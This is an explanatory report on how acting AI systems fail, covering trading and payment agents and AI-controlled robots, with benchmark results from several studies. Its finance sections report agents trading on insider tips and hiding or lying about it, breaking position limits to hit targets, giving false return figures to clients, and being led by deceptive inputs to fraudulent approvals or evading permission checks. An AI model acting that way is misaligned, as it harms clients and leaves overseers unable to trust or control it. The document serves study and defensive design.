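Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably wouldn't have avoided hitting the woman. Koopman emphasises that Exponent also found the car would have missed her if it had begun braking when she landed in its lane. The industry promotes its cars as having superhuman reactions, so matching a human driver is arguably too low a standard. Koopman also recommends assuming that the commissioned reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. As for the dragging, even Exponent found that an attentive human driver would have noticed an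 impact and investigated before driving on.

The car began pulling over without waiting for remote help. By the time the remote staff connected, it was a few seconds from stopping, and they could do little.

### What carries over to AI agents

Knight's router was conventional software, and its failure began with forgotten code and a missed server, not a fault in a model. Cruise's car used machine learning for some functions, including predicting how people and vehicles would move. Neither system was a language-model agent, so the two cases don't show how often such an agent will make errors or what kind it will make.

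In both cases, software could act much faster than people could respond, and it had no correct record of what its last action had done. Those conditions can arise whatever kind of system produces the action, so the lessons about what happens after an error do carry over.

A language model that takes several seconds to choose each order can't make 1,500 trades a second by itself, but it can start a conventional program that does. A firm can also run thousands of agents at once.

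### When in doubt, stop

An obvious rule for a system that acts is to stop when in doubt. Stopping was the right response for both Knight, which should have disconnected its router, and Cruise, whose car should have stayed where it was after hitting someone.

But the rule works only if something detects the uncertainty. Knight's router had no uncertainty to detect, and Cruise's software wrongly classified the collision as one that required pulling over. A better trigger is a fact that engineers can check without relying on the system's confidence. A router could halt when it has traded more shares than the customer ordered. After any collision that might involve a person, a car could stay still until remote staff have checked the scene. Koopman similarly recommends that a car not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is clear, including anyone who might be under the car.

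The rule also assumes that stopping is safe, which isn't true of every machine or trade.

| System | What can happen if it stops at once | Safer fallback | What the fallback needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm holding a load | The load falls if the grip depends on power | Lock the grip and joints, then lower the load | Brakes that work without power, and clear space below |
| Balancing humanoid robot | It falls over if its motors switch off | Crouch or sit down first | A few more seconds of power and balance control |
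| Car in a live lane | Another vehicle hits it from behind | Pull over | An accurate picture of its surroundings |
| Trader with an unhedged position | Losses continue as prices move | Hedge or reduce the position | Market access and a correct record of holdings |

Suppose an agent buys $1 million of shares and plans to sell $1 million of index futures to offset a fall in the market. If someone halts it between the two orders and the shares then fall 5% with the market, the firm loses about $50,000, most of which the futures would have covered. Stopping Knight's router would likewise have prevented new trades but left the firm with the positions it had already built up. A trading firm therefore has to decide both whether to stop adding positions and what to do with those it has.

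Many of the safer fallbacks rely on abilities that may have just failed. A humanoid with a faulty balance controller can't use it to sit down, and software that has misjudged a collision shouldn't be relied on to find the car a place to park. A robot arm is easier to make safe because a spring can apply its brakes when the power fails, but locking the joints is the wrong response if the arm has pinned someone against a table.

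Cruise already had a graded version of the stopping rule for malfunctions. A car with a minor fault could finish its shift. With more serious faults, it would return to base after its trip, pull over, or slow to a stop away from intersections. A car that completely lost its main driving system would stop in its lane. This is sensible because a car should look for a better place to stop only if it can still drive there safely. But Exponent found no earlier hardware or software fault that contributed to the crash, so nothing triggered a fault response until the car's wheels slipped against the woman's body. Without that slip, according to Koopman, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

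Stopping too readily can also cause problems. Cruise's cars had previously blocked traffic and obstructed emergency crews, and Koopman suspects that criticism of those incidents may have encouraged the company to make its cars clear the road quickly. Braking can itself be dangerous. In 2024, Cruise recalled software that could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind (*Software may cause unexpected braking*, 2024). A brief wait after a collision is still easy to justify, since collisions with people are rare and driving on can be catastrophic, but a rule that stopped the car for every unfamiliar object would be much harder to justify.

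### What can be undone

If a system can't stop safely in time, someone may still be able to repair the damage afterward. For payments, whether they can depends as much on the payment method as on the amount.

| Effect | Who can undo it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Card payment | The card issuer and network, through a dispute | The merchant's loss, or a rejected dispute |
| Settled bank transfer | Usually the recipient, or a court | The whole loss if the money has moved on |
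| Confirmed crypto transaction | Whoever controls the receiving address | The whole loss if they refuse |
| Injury | Nobody | Pain, disability or death, even with compensation |

Card payments are the easiest of these to reverse, but their protections mainly cover fraud and goods that never arrive. A customer whose agent books the wrong flight may have no grounds for a dispute, because she authorised the agent to pay.

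Share trades are reversible in a weaker sense. If an agent wrongly sells $10,000 of stock and the price rises 3% before the client notices, buying the shares back costs her an extra $300, plus any fees and tax. The longer she takes to notice, the further the price can move.

Designers can sometimes give people time to cancel an irreversible action by delaying it. In the earlier example, an agent drafts a $40,000 payment to a fraudster's account. If the bank holds the first transfer to any new account for 24 hours, the firm has a day to phone the supplier and cancel the payment. The hold also delays legitimate payments, so a bank might reserve it for large sums and new recipients.

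## How AI agents fail at financial tasks

Unlike Knight's router, which followed fixed rules, an agent built on a language model decides what to buy or pay by reading text. This makes it useful for tasks nobody has reduced to rules, but it can also give a sensible-sounding explanation for a bad order.

### Inside a trading or payment agent

A language model by itself only produces text. Ordinary software around it fetches data, puts it in the model's prompt and turns part of the reply into an order. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) divides a trading agent into four components: market intelligence, strategy formulation, portfolio and ledger handling, and trade execution. Splitting strategy formulation into analysis and decision gives five steps, which also fit an agent that pays bills.

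| Step | Trading agent | Payment agent | Characteristic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Take in data | Fetches prices and news | Reads an invoice | Uses an old price or a false report |
| 2. Analyse | Assesses each stock | Matches the invoice to a purchase order | Misreads an instruction |
| 3. Decide | Chooses a stock and an amount | Chooses an amount and a date | Breaks a limit to reach a target |
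| 4. Consult the record | Looks up holdings and cash | Looks up earlier payments | Misses yesterday's purchase or payment |
| 5. Act | Sends an order to the broker | Sends the money | Fills in the wrong field, or acts without permission |

A small mistake at any step can have a large effect. If a client with $100,000 in shares asks an agent to cut her exposure by 10%, it should sell $10,000 worth. If it reads "by" as "to", it sells $90,000 worth. If an agent is trying to buy $500 worth of a $200 stock but enters 500 as the number of shares, it orders $100,000 worth.

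The broker's reply goes into the record, which the agent uses in its next cycle. Yan and colleagues call an agent *adaptive* if the model chooses which tools to call and when, whereas a *procedural* agent goes through the same stages every time.

AI agents can fail at financial tasks through errors of competence, authority or objective. An agent makes an error of competence when it gets the facts, the reasoning or the use of a tool wrong. It makes an error of authority when it takes an action that nobody permitted, even if the action is correct. It makes an error of objective when it pursues its target by means that the people who set the target would forbid.

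If an agent puts 25% of a portfolio into one stock despite a 10% limit, it may have miscounted its shares (a failure of competence). It may have followed an employee who had no power to waive the limit (authority). Or it may have broken the limit because no permitted trade could reach its return target (objective). The account statement looks the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Better data would fix the miscount, and a permission check would block the invalid waiver. Neither would necessarily stop an agent from breaking the limit to reach its return target, and a more capable agent might find more ways to reach it.

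### Finding the right facts

*When Hallucination Costs Millions* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 178 questions about cryptocurrency markets. The questions came from real users, and the researchers could check the answers against market data. The models answered first from memory, getting 12–28% right, and then with 23 tools, including web search and specialised databases. With tools, the best model, GPT-5, got 67.4% right.

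The researchers had confirmed that every question could be answered with the right tools, so many of the remaining errors came from choosing the wrong tool. One question asked how many new tokens people had launched in a given month on Pump.fun, a token-creation site. A single call to a data service would have returned the number. None of the 17 models got it right, because they searched the web instead and pieced together answers from outdated blog posts and social media. Across the test, 55.5% of tool calls went to Google or Twitter searches and 35.6% to specialised blockchain tools.

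As a baseline, 16 junior analysts averaged 80%, but they answered only a tenth of the questions, or about 18. With so few questions, the gap between them and GPT-5 is roughly two questions. The models also date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

The difference between first and repeated attempts should matter for longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 39.3% of tasks right on its first attempt, and 62.4% right in at least one of five attempts. Someone using an advisory system can ask again when an answer looks odd, but an agent may already have sent an irreversible payment.

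Dai and colleagues describe their test as one of high-stakes financial decisions, but the models only answered questions, without placing trades or moving money. *TraderBench* (2026) criticizes question-and-answer tests in general for measuring what agents know rather than how they act as prices and positions change.

### Acting on thin or old information

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) directly tested the trading decisions of three recent models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models received 108 snapshots of a simulated account that held 300 shares of Microsoft, JPMorgan or Exxon, and had to reply to each with an order to buy, sell or hold. Half of the snapshots included one unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts.

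Luna sold in 77% of the cases with the report, and DeepSeek and Gemini sold in all of them. When the models sold, they sold all or nearly all of the shares. No real money moved in this test either.

Selling isn't obviously wrong, since a cautious human trader might also reduce a holding on such news. The test also gave the models no way to look for a second source. But the models could have held or sold a third of the position, and they almost never sold only part of it. Many agents reacting this way could also move the price, a separate problem from one agent's mistake.

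Some models were more sceptical of other false news. When Wang and Saxena replayed two old false reports, Luna chose to hold in 318 of 324 decisions, usually explaining that the news needed confirmation. One of the reports, from 2013, mentioned Barack Obama. Gemini sold in only 28% of cases when the report named him, but in 96% when the researchers replaced his name with "the President". It had probably recognised the original as a famous hoax from its training data instead of judging whether the claim was plausible. A test that reuses well-known events can therefore make an agent look more careful than it is.

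When given no news, the three models followed quite different strategies. After the price fell 6% and the position was already losing money, DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases and Luna never sold. A firm that replaces one model with another may therefore change its trading strategy even if it keeps the same instructions.

Accurate data can also go stale before the agent acts on it. Wang and Saxena timed TradingAgents, a popular academic design in which several language-model "analysts" debate before a trade. Even its fastest configuration typically took more than 240 seconds to reach a decision. A four-minute delay hardly matters for a monthly savings plan, but in a falling market the agent may send an order based on an outdated price.

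Giving an agent more information can lead it to take more risk. When Yan and colleagues gave their adaptive agent genuine news as well as prices, its return over a simulated month rose from 7.8% to 11.6%, but its largest holding peaked at 80% of the portfolio, up from 39%. The agent had put most of the money into one stock, where an overconfident adviser would only have made a one-sided recommendation.

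### From a faulty record to a concentrated position

Suppose a client has $100,000 in cash and wants to hold $8,000 of shares in a chip maker. Her assistant reads her holdings from a file that never updates because of a bug, so the file always shows zero shares.

An assistant that only advises suggests on Monday that an investor buy $8,000 of a stock, and she does. On Tuesday it repeats the suggestion. She remembers Monday's order, so she ignores the suggestion and perhaps reports the bug.

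If the assistant can trade, it buys $8,000 of the stock on Monday, finds no shares in its record on Tuesday, and buys again. If the price stays steady, it holds $8,000 × n of the stock after n days.

| End of trading day | Advisory version, client ignores repeats | Acting version | Loss if the stock then falls 25% (advisory / acting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8,000 | $8,000 | $2,000 / $2,000 |
| 5 | $8,000 | $40,000 | $2,000 / $10,000 |
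| 12 | $8,000 | $96,000 | $2,000 / $24,000 |

The agent stops on the thirteenth day only because the client has run out of cash. Each purchase is the right response to the record, so someone who checked the agent's reasoning on any one day would find nothing wrong. The fault is in the loop between the orders and the record, as it was at Knight.

Yan and colleagues replayed real prices of about 100 large Nasdaq stocks from October 2025 to agents that each started with $5,000 of simulated money. They changed one component at a time and compared the results with an undisturbed run. When they made the record of holdings always show zero for one stock, the adaptive agent kept buying it, and the agent's largest position peaked at 63% of the portfolio, compared with 39% in the undisturbed run.

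The agent's return also rose from 7.8% to 9.8%, because it had bought more in a rising market. Anyone judging by profit alone would have concluded that the bug had improved the agent.

The procedural agent had the opposite fault. Its record always showed a holding to sell, so it kept selling. Because the simulation allowed short selling, these sales became a growing bet against a rising market, and the account fell from $5,000 to about $1,929. Its cash balance kept rising because short sales bring in cash, so a monitor that tracked only cash would have made the account look healthy.

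The researchers introduced the faults on purpose, so this test shows what a faulty record can do but not how often one arises. The test covered one month and left out trading fees, and the researchers didn't name the language model. The undisturbed adaptive agent's gain works out to about 150% a year, but nobody should expect it to earn that, because a one-month replay is weak evidence about returns in general.

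In one case, from another experiment, the agent seemed to lose track of its holdings by itself. It sold all nine of its Apple shares, then reported the next day that it still held them, valued them at $2,336 and decided to do nothing. Yan and colleagues attribute this to a failure of the agent's memory. However, their summary of that day's inputs mentions a portfolio reconciliation indicating that the agent had kept some holdings, so it may just have relied on bad data.

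Either way, comparing the agent's record with the broker's before each order would have caught the error. Developers have to build this check, but it doesn't require a better model.

### Safeguards missing from published designs

Wang and Saxena looked for such safeguards in 15 academic designs for trading agents. They rated each design's robustness on four criteria, R1 to R4.

| Criterion | What a robust agent would do | Designs with partial credit | Designs with none |
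|---|---|---|---|
| R1: foresight | Notice warning signs of a crash | 5 | 10 |
| R2: reaction | Halt risky orders without waiting for the language model | 3 | 12 |
| R3: containment | Enforce stop-losses and caps on exposure | 6 | 9 |
| R4: recovery | Readjust its strategy after a crash | 7 | 8 |

No design earned full credit on any of the four. The ratings are based on the papers' descriptions, not on tests of running agents, so a safeguard that seems to be missing may only have been left out of the paper.

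Wang and Saxena also audited the code of the seven designs that had released it. None enforced a stop-loss or a position limit outside the language model. In TradingAgents, for example, the model fills in a stop-loss when it writes its report, but no code enforces it. The QuantAgent paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but the released code contains neither.

The seven designs are research prototypes. None can send an order to a broker as released, and someone who connects one to a real account might add limits, or the broker might impose its own. The ratings are therefore weak evidence about the services of Robinhood or Interactive Brokers. They matter more for hobbyists and small firms. More than 100,000 users have starred TradingAgents on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and some of them may assume that it already manages risk because its design includes a risk-management team.

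### Actions nobody permitted

A company might let an agent draft payments for an accountant to send. Suppose the agent notices that a genuine $12,000 invoice is due that evening, finds that its access token also works for sending money, and pays the invoice itself. The supplier, amount and date are all correct, and the company avoids a late fee. But the company now knows that the agent will act outside its permissions when it has a good reason, and that it might also do so for a bad reason in the future.

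A test that scores only outcomes would count this payment as a success. To detect errors of authority, a test has to specify what the agent may do and record what it does.

*FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of this type. Agents perform 31 simulated tasks, such as approving loans and reviewing international transfers, in databases that they can change. The test environment includes permission checks, regulatory rules and a log of every action. The paper formally defines failure by the agent's tool call and the resulting state of the database as well as the conversation, so an agent that only writes something improper hasn't necessarily failed. The databases were isolated from any real bank, and no real money moved.

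Deceptive inputs led the ten models to break a rule in between 6.7% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 50% (Qwen3-Max) of 856 test cases. The cases consisted of eight attempts on each of 107 weaknesses. At least one attempt succeeded against Haiku on 26% of the weaknesses. If its failures had been independent, that figure would have been about 43% (1 − 0.933⁸). Haiku's failures were therefore concentrated in particular weaknesses, which a firm could look for and fix.

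Errors of authority, in which agents gave fraudulent approvals or evaded permission checks, made up 46% of the weaknesses. Most of the rest were information leaks or breaches of other regulations. The test also counts every failure equally, whether the agent exposes one address or approves a large loan.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the Claude models did better partly because they tended to respond to ambiguous requests with clarifying questions. Adding a separate model to screen requests was less promising. The screening model that caught the most attacks, Llama Guard 4, detected 61% of them but also flagged 30% of legitimate requests. At a bank with 10,000 requests a day, ten of them malicious, it would flag about six of the malicious requests and nearly 3,000 legitimate ones.

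An agent can also exceed its authority because someone on its own side asks it to. Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, studied this with eight models and 828 simulated cases, again without real money. The agents managed portfolios, quoted prices, advised clients, set wages and ran online platforms. Some faced pressure only from a performance target, some from a user who explicitly requested a violation, and some from a third party such as a manager or client.

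In one set of cases, an agent recommended investments and could see both data it was allowed to use, such as the client's income, and data it wasn't, such as her past transactions. When the models were given only a target to meet, none used the forbidden data in more than 4% of cases. When the user asked them to use it, the rates ranged from 5% to 56%. GLM-5 had the highest rate, although it had the lowest violation rate in the study overall.

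GLM-5's behaviour is understandable, since agents are supposed to do what users ask. But a bank employee who uses an agent may not have the authority to let it use a client's data. The agent has to work out whose permission it needs, and it can't do that just from an instruction to be helpful.

### Reaching a target by forbidden means

Poorly specified objectives were a problem before language-model agents. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes a 2022 experiment in which Shearer and colleagues trained an agent to maximise profit. The agent learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, which misled other traders about the state of the market. Its reward did not distinguish profit made this way from any other profit.

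In 2023, Scheurer and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 would break a rule it could understand by having it play an investment manager in a simulated stock market. They put it under pressure to perform and gave it an insider tip. GPT-4 traded on the tip and then, without being instructed to lie, left it out of its report to a fictional manager.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) disputes how much this reveals about GPT-4's intentions. The model was continuing a story that already contained a tip, a struggling firm and a demanding boss, and the experiment may only show that GPT-4 can write a consistent deceitful character. Its probability of making the trade also changed substantially depending on whether the prompt encouraged profit or discouraged insider trading.

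This dispute matters little to whether a past trade was legal, because an agent playing a dishonest manager in a real account would still have placed a real order. It matters more for prevention. A firm can reduce the behaviour by changing the prompt and easing the pressure if the behaviour depends on the story, but a model with a more general tendency to deceive might behave well under the new prompt and deceive someone elsewhere.

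In a later rerun, reported in *When Agents Collude* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B traded on a similar tip, then told its manager that the idea had come from further market analysis. This result provides little evidence about today's leading models because Llama-3.1-8B is a small model from 2024.

Ling and colleagues' study is a better guide to newer models, although it involves different rules. Overall, the models broke a rule in 8.5% to 40.6% of the cases in which they acted. In one group of cases, a portfolio manager had a return target and a limit on how much it could hold in one asset. The researchers tested whether the models kept to the limit in separate decisions and in a 30-period simulation in which the target rose after every ten periods. The table gives the percentage of actions that broke the limit.

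| Model | Separate decisions, target only | Separate decisions, user requests a breach | Periods 1–10 | Periods 11–20 | Periods 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 92 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 45 |
| o3-mini | 55 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 93 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 77 |
| Qwen3-Max | 19 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 60 |
| GLM-5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 100 |
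| Qwen2.5-7B | 94 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

No model broke the limit when a user openly asked it to, but GPT-5.4-mini broke it in 92% of cases when it was given only a return target. A return target doesn't draw attention to the rule the way a request to break it does.

This pattern doesn't hold for every rule. When the agents set wages, they paid less than the legal minimum in 0–25% of cases when given only a target, and in 44–100% when a user asked them to. Six of the eight models broke more rules overall when asked to. A firm therefore needs to test both situations.

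In the 30-period simulation, models began breaking the limit when the target rose beyond what any permitted trade could achieve. They should have stayed within the limit and missed the target. In a matched simulation where the target stayed at its first level, no model broke the limit, so the rising target was almost certainly the cause.

It's less clear that the models knowingly chose profit over the rule. An agent that never checked the limit would also have complied while the target was low, since it had no reason to make a large trade. That would be a failure of competence, and a reminder might fix it. The wage simulation suggests that carelessness doesn't fully explain the violations. When a cost target fell below the legal minimum wage, GPT-5.4, GLM-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash never paid an illegal wage, although the first two had broken the position limit almost every time. Perhaps these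 models treat a minimum wage as a firmer rule than a portfolio limit.

GPT-5.4 broke the position limit in 2% of decisions when tested on them separately, but in every action once the target became impossible. This suggests that testing an agent on separate decisions may not be enough to certify it. The change was also sudden. For most of the models, a monitor that looked for a gradual rise in violations would have raised no alarm until the agent was already breaking the limit in nearly every trade.

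GPT-4's other offence in 2023 was concealment, and how often newer models conceal information varies by task. When Ling and colleagues' agents wrote portfolio reports, they played down bad results in at most 4% of cases. That figure may be too low, because the language model that judged the reports tended to miss this type of violation.

The agents did much worse in sales conversations. In one scenario, a client mentions that a competitor advertises a higher return, and the agent can either match the figure or give its own product's true return. When given only a performance target, GPT-5.4 gave false information in 52% of such cases and GLM-5 in 62%. The automatic scoring couldn't tell a lie from a mistake. But neither model gave a false figure when a user asked for one, so testing them only with such requests would have missed this problem.

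## How AI-controlled robots fail

A robot can fail even when its reasoning is sound, because it also has to work out facts from camera images and then move objects without dropping them. A trading agent, by contrast, gets most of its facts from recorded prices, balances and documents.

### One instruction, two designs

Suppose someone tells a household robot, "Pour the rest of the cleaner into the mop bucket." Two bottles stand by the sink, one of floor soap and one of acidic limescale remover. The bucket already contains diluted bleach. Adding the soap would be fine, but limescale remover and bleach together give off chlorine, a poisonous gas.

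In one common design, a language model plans the task and calls fixed *skills*, which are small programs for single movements. The model receives the instruction, a camera image and a list of the available skills. It might reply with four calls: pick up bottle 2, move it above the bucket, tilt it until it's empty, and put it down. Separate control software then computes the joint movements for each call.

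In the other design, a VLA turns the images and the instruction directly into movements. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides such a system into three modules. The perception module encodes the camera images, the instruction and readings such as joint angles. The "brain", usually a pretrained vision-language model, combines these encoded inputs, and the action module produces movement commands. A command for one arm might consist of seven numbers: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation, and one for whether it is open. These numbers don't identify a bottle, so an onlooker can't tell which bottle the robot has chosen until the arm moves towards it.

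| Stage | Planner with fixed skills | VLA | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception: detecting what is there | The planner reads an image or a list of detected objects | The network encodes each new image | The label on the limescale remover faces the wall |
| Grounding: matching words to objects | The planner writes "bottle 2" | The network does this internally | "The cleaner" is matched to the wrong bottle |
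| Planning: choosing the steps | The planner writes a list of skills | The network does this internally | The robot ignores the bleach in the bucket |
| Motion: carrying out the steps | Each skill controls the arm | The network outputs movement commands | The wet bottle slips |

A planner's written steps make some of these errors easier to find. If the log lists "bottle 2" and bottle 2 contains limescale remover, the error occurred during grounding or earlier. But the planner can use only the skills on its list, so if the bottle slips and spills, the robot can't clean up unless someone has written a skill for wiping the floor. A VLA has no such list, although it may still perform badly on movements its training didn't include.

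Many developers now combine the designs. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a pair of models that Google DeepMind released in July 2026. One, Gemini Robotics ER 2, plans the task and calls the other, a VLA named Gemini Robotics 2, to carry out the movements.

The planner then has to judge from video whether the VLA has finished each step. Hansen and Xu (2026) reported in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the planner placed a video frame in the correct fifth of a task 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. When it had to find the exact moment of an event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, it was off by an average of 0.96 seconds. If the liquid pours at 50 millilitres a second, stopping that late adds 48 millilitres, which would overfill a coffee cup but hardly matter in a mop bucket.

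### Ordinary movements in dangerous places

*Physical safety* concerns how a robot moves, including its force, its speed and whether it hits anything. *Semantic safety* concerns whether an action is safe in its context. Pouring limescale remover into bleach is semantically unsafe, even if the robot pours slowly and spills nothing.

Engineers can describe much of physical safety in numbers. The energy of a moving arm is ½mv², so halving its speed cuts the energy of a collision to a quarter, whatever the arm is carrying and why. The arm's controller can enforce a speed limit without recognising any objects. Semantic safety depends on context and has no comparable measure. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a filter for physical safety can't infer that handing over a knife is dangerous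 in a given context, while a model that can infer this may be too slow to prevent a collision. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card* recommends pairing a vision-language-action (VLA) model with both a reasoning model for semantic safety and low-level controllers for collisions and force.

Chatbot developers already train models to refuse harmful requests, and this training would probably stop a robot from making chlorine gas if the user asked for it. But the user in the example asked for something harmless. Neither the instruction nor any of the four skill calls mentions bleach, so the robot can discover the danger only by looking in the bucket and reading the labels.

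*Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, 2026) argues that robots need layered safeguards that take context into account. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* illustrates this with a kettle. The kettle's tilt, flow rate and path are the same whether the boiling water lands in a mug or on a child's hand, so no list of forbidden movements could separate the two. On this view, robot safety depends on the situation, whereas chatbot safety is absolute, because a chatbot shouldn't give anyone a bomb recipe.

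Whether a request is safe can depend on context for chatbots as well as robots. For example, whether a chatbot should explain the lethal dose of a drug can depend on who is asking and why. But a robot has to perceive its context, whereas a chatbot gets it in words. A robot's context can also change after it has accepted the task. It may be safe to pour from a kettle when the robot picks it up but unsafe four seconds later, when a child reaches for the mug. A refusal check that runs only when the instruction arrives would miss this change.

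Refusing can also be the wrong response once a robot has started a task. If it notices the bleach halfway through pouring limescale remover, it should turn the bottle upright, move it away and warn someone, because freezing in place would keep the liquid flowing. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) criticises tests that check only whether a robot accepts or refuses an instruction, and also assesses how the robot chooses between recovering by itself and handing over to a person.

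People can also deliberately trick AI-controlled robots into unsafe actions, which researchers have demonstrated on commercial robots.

### When failure looks like refusal

A robot that drops a fork on its way to an electrical socket hasn't refused to put the fork in the socket. Tests that count only completed tasks can't tell the difference, so they may rate a clumsy robot as safe. Three results need separate measurements:

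- Task success: the robot completes a safe instruction.
- Unsafe execution: the robot completes a dangerous instruction, or comes close.
- Refusal: the robot could have completed a dangerous instruction but declines to.

SafeAgentBench, an earlier test, gives AI agents hazardous tasks and assesses whether they recognise the risk or plan safely. It focuses on planning and only partly covers physics and low-level movement. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests like this rarely separate a robot's judgment from its skill.

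Their own test uses pairs of tasks that require nearly the same movement. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank on a tray or a cooktop. In another, it inserts an object into a harmless slot or an electrical socket. If the robot completes both the safe task and the dangerous one, lack of skill can't explain its behaviour.

Chen and colleagues trained four vision-language-action models (VLAs) on 1,000 simulated demonstrations of ten safe tasks, then tested them on a safe and a dangerous version of each task. As the VLAs became better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the dangerous ones, which they had never seen in training. Early in training, one of them, π0, never managed to put a harmful object, such as medication or a battery, into a drink. By the end, it did so in 34% of runs and completed the safe version in 33%.

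The researchers also recorded how far each robot got. An *attempt* meant the gripper came within 10 centimetres of the relevant object, and a *commit* meant the robot reached a position where the harm was imminent. On the socket task, a VLA called NORA completed the dangerous version slightly less often than another called VLA-Adapter (34% against 36%), but it committed more often (62% against 46%). NORA's lower completion rate isn't good evidence that it is safer, because it was simply worse at finishing the task.

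A robot trained only to carry out instructions unsurprisingly carries out dangerous ones. But the vision-language model inside a VLA has also learned from large amounts of text and images, and this didn't prevent the dangerous actions. Chen and colleagues suspect that training on movements suppresses or bypasses what the model had learned about danger, because a separate vision-language model recognised every electrical, fire and privacy hazard when asked to judge the same scenes. However, that model has about 32 billion parameters, while the language model inside π0 has about 2 billion and may never have learned to recognise these hazards.

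The judge missed every hazard to property and would have let the robot throw valuables in the bin. It also relied heavily on the wording of the task. Given only the text, it caught 92% of the dangerous cases but also flagged 25% of the safe ones. Adding the image reduced false alarms to 14%, but it also reduced the share of dangerous cases caught to 83%. Given only the image, the judge caught 24%. The instructions in HazardArena often name the danger, as in inserting a fork into a power strip, so a judge that depends on wording might do considerably worse with an instruction that doesn't, such as "Pour the rest of the cleaner into the mop bucket."

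### The same test on a physical arm

Chen and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with π0 controlling a real Franka Panda arm, a common research robot. They used a soft mannequin in place of the baby, disconnected the power strip, and had a supervisor keep an emergency stop within reach. They ran 100 trials of every instruction in each of five task families. They compared the original π0 with a version trained on an equal mix of safe tasks and refusals. In a refusal, the arm approaches the scene and returns to a safe position.

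| Task | Safe version completed, original (%) | Safe version completed, with refusal training (%) | Dangerous version completed, original (%) | Dangerous version completed, with refusal training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand an object to a baby | 89 | 83 | 82 | 0 |
| Throw away valuables | 42 | 35 | 41 | 0 |
| Throw away a cigarette | 37 | 55 | 33 | 0 |
| Insert an object into an outlet | 33 | 33 | 25 | 1 |
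| Mix cleaners | 29 | 31 | 17 | 1 |
| Average | 46.0 | 47.4 | 39.6 | 0.4 |

Dividing the robot's completion rate on dangerous instructions by its rate on safe ones roughly adjusts for skill. If context made no difference to the robot's behavior, the ratio would be about 1. The original π0 completed 198 of 500 dangerous instructions, for a ratio of 0.86. After refusal training, it completed two, and the ratio fell to 0.01.

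A robot controlled by π0, a vision-language-action (VLA) model, handed a dangerous object to a doll. This was arguably not a mistake, since a doll can't be hurt. But π0 also went ahead with the socket task, where the power strip looked the same whether or not it was live. In simulation, the other three VLA models showed a similar pattern across food, fire and chemical hazards.

The low rate for mixing cleaners is weak evidence of safety. The task is long, and Chen and colleagues note that the arm sometimes began the dangerous procedure but failed because of a bad grasp or accumulated errors. A better gripper might raise the rate even if the robot's decisions stayed the same.

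Refusal training greatly improved the robot's safety and reduced its performance on safe tasks little, if at all. But the researchers generated the training refusals from the same scenario templates as the test, so a robot that refuses to put a fork in a socket may not refuse to put a wet sponge in a toaster. In simulation, most of the remaining failures involved pairs of tasks that are easily confused, such as safe and dangerous handovers to a baby. Surprisingly, the physical arm completed none of its 100 dangerous handovers. Safe and dangerous handovers may have been easier to tell apart in the mannequin trials, but testing this would take more varied trials.

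### Can better models recognise the danger?

Google DeepMind has developed a series of safety tests called ASIMOV, starting with *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced the second version, which draws on American hospital injury reports and industrial robot standards. This version includes 319 written scenarios, 287 short AI-generated videos and 164 images with rules about a robot's limits. People labelled the correct answers. The models answered questions but did not control robots.

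GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the type of injury risk in written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average. They were less accurate at judging how a proposed action would change the risk; the best model scored 74%. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 were 27% and 40% worse at recognising risks from video than from text. Gemini's drop was smaller, but Google used its own models to write the scenarios and generate the videos, which may have favoured Gemini.

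The models did worst when they had to combine a rule with an image. In one example, a robot can lift up to 10 kilograms with each arm and 20 kilograms in total. The model has to point to the objects in a picture that meet these limits, which means estimating their weight by sight. The models broke the rules in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

These results support Robey and colleagues' argument that knowing about danger in words is not enough. But they are also the best evidence that the problem may not be permanent. Violations fell when the models reasoned more before answering, especially in smaller models, though going from medium to high effort didn't consistently help the GPT models.

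Jindal and colleagues then trained a robotics model on 200 examples of a fixed procedure. The model had to list every object in the image, label each one as allowed or not, and then answer. After training, it broke fewer rules than any of the major models, and its reasoning was half as long as before. In the kitchen, the same procedure would make a robot list both bottles and the bucket before choosing one, but it wouldn't help if the robot mistook the bleach for water.

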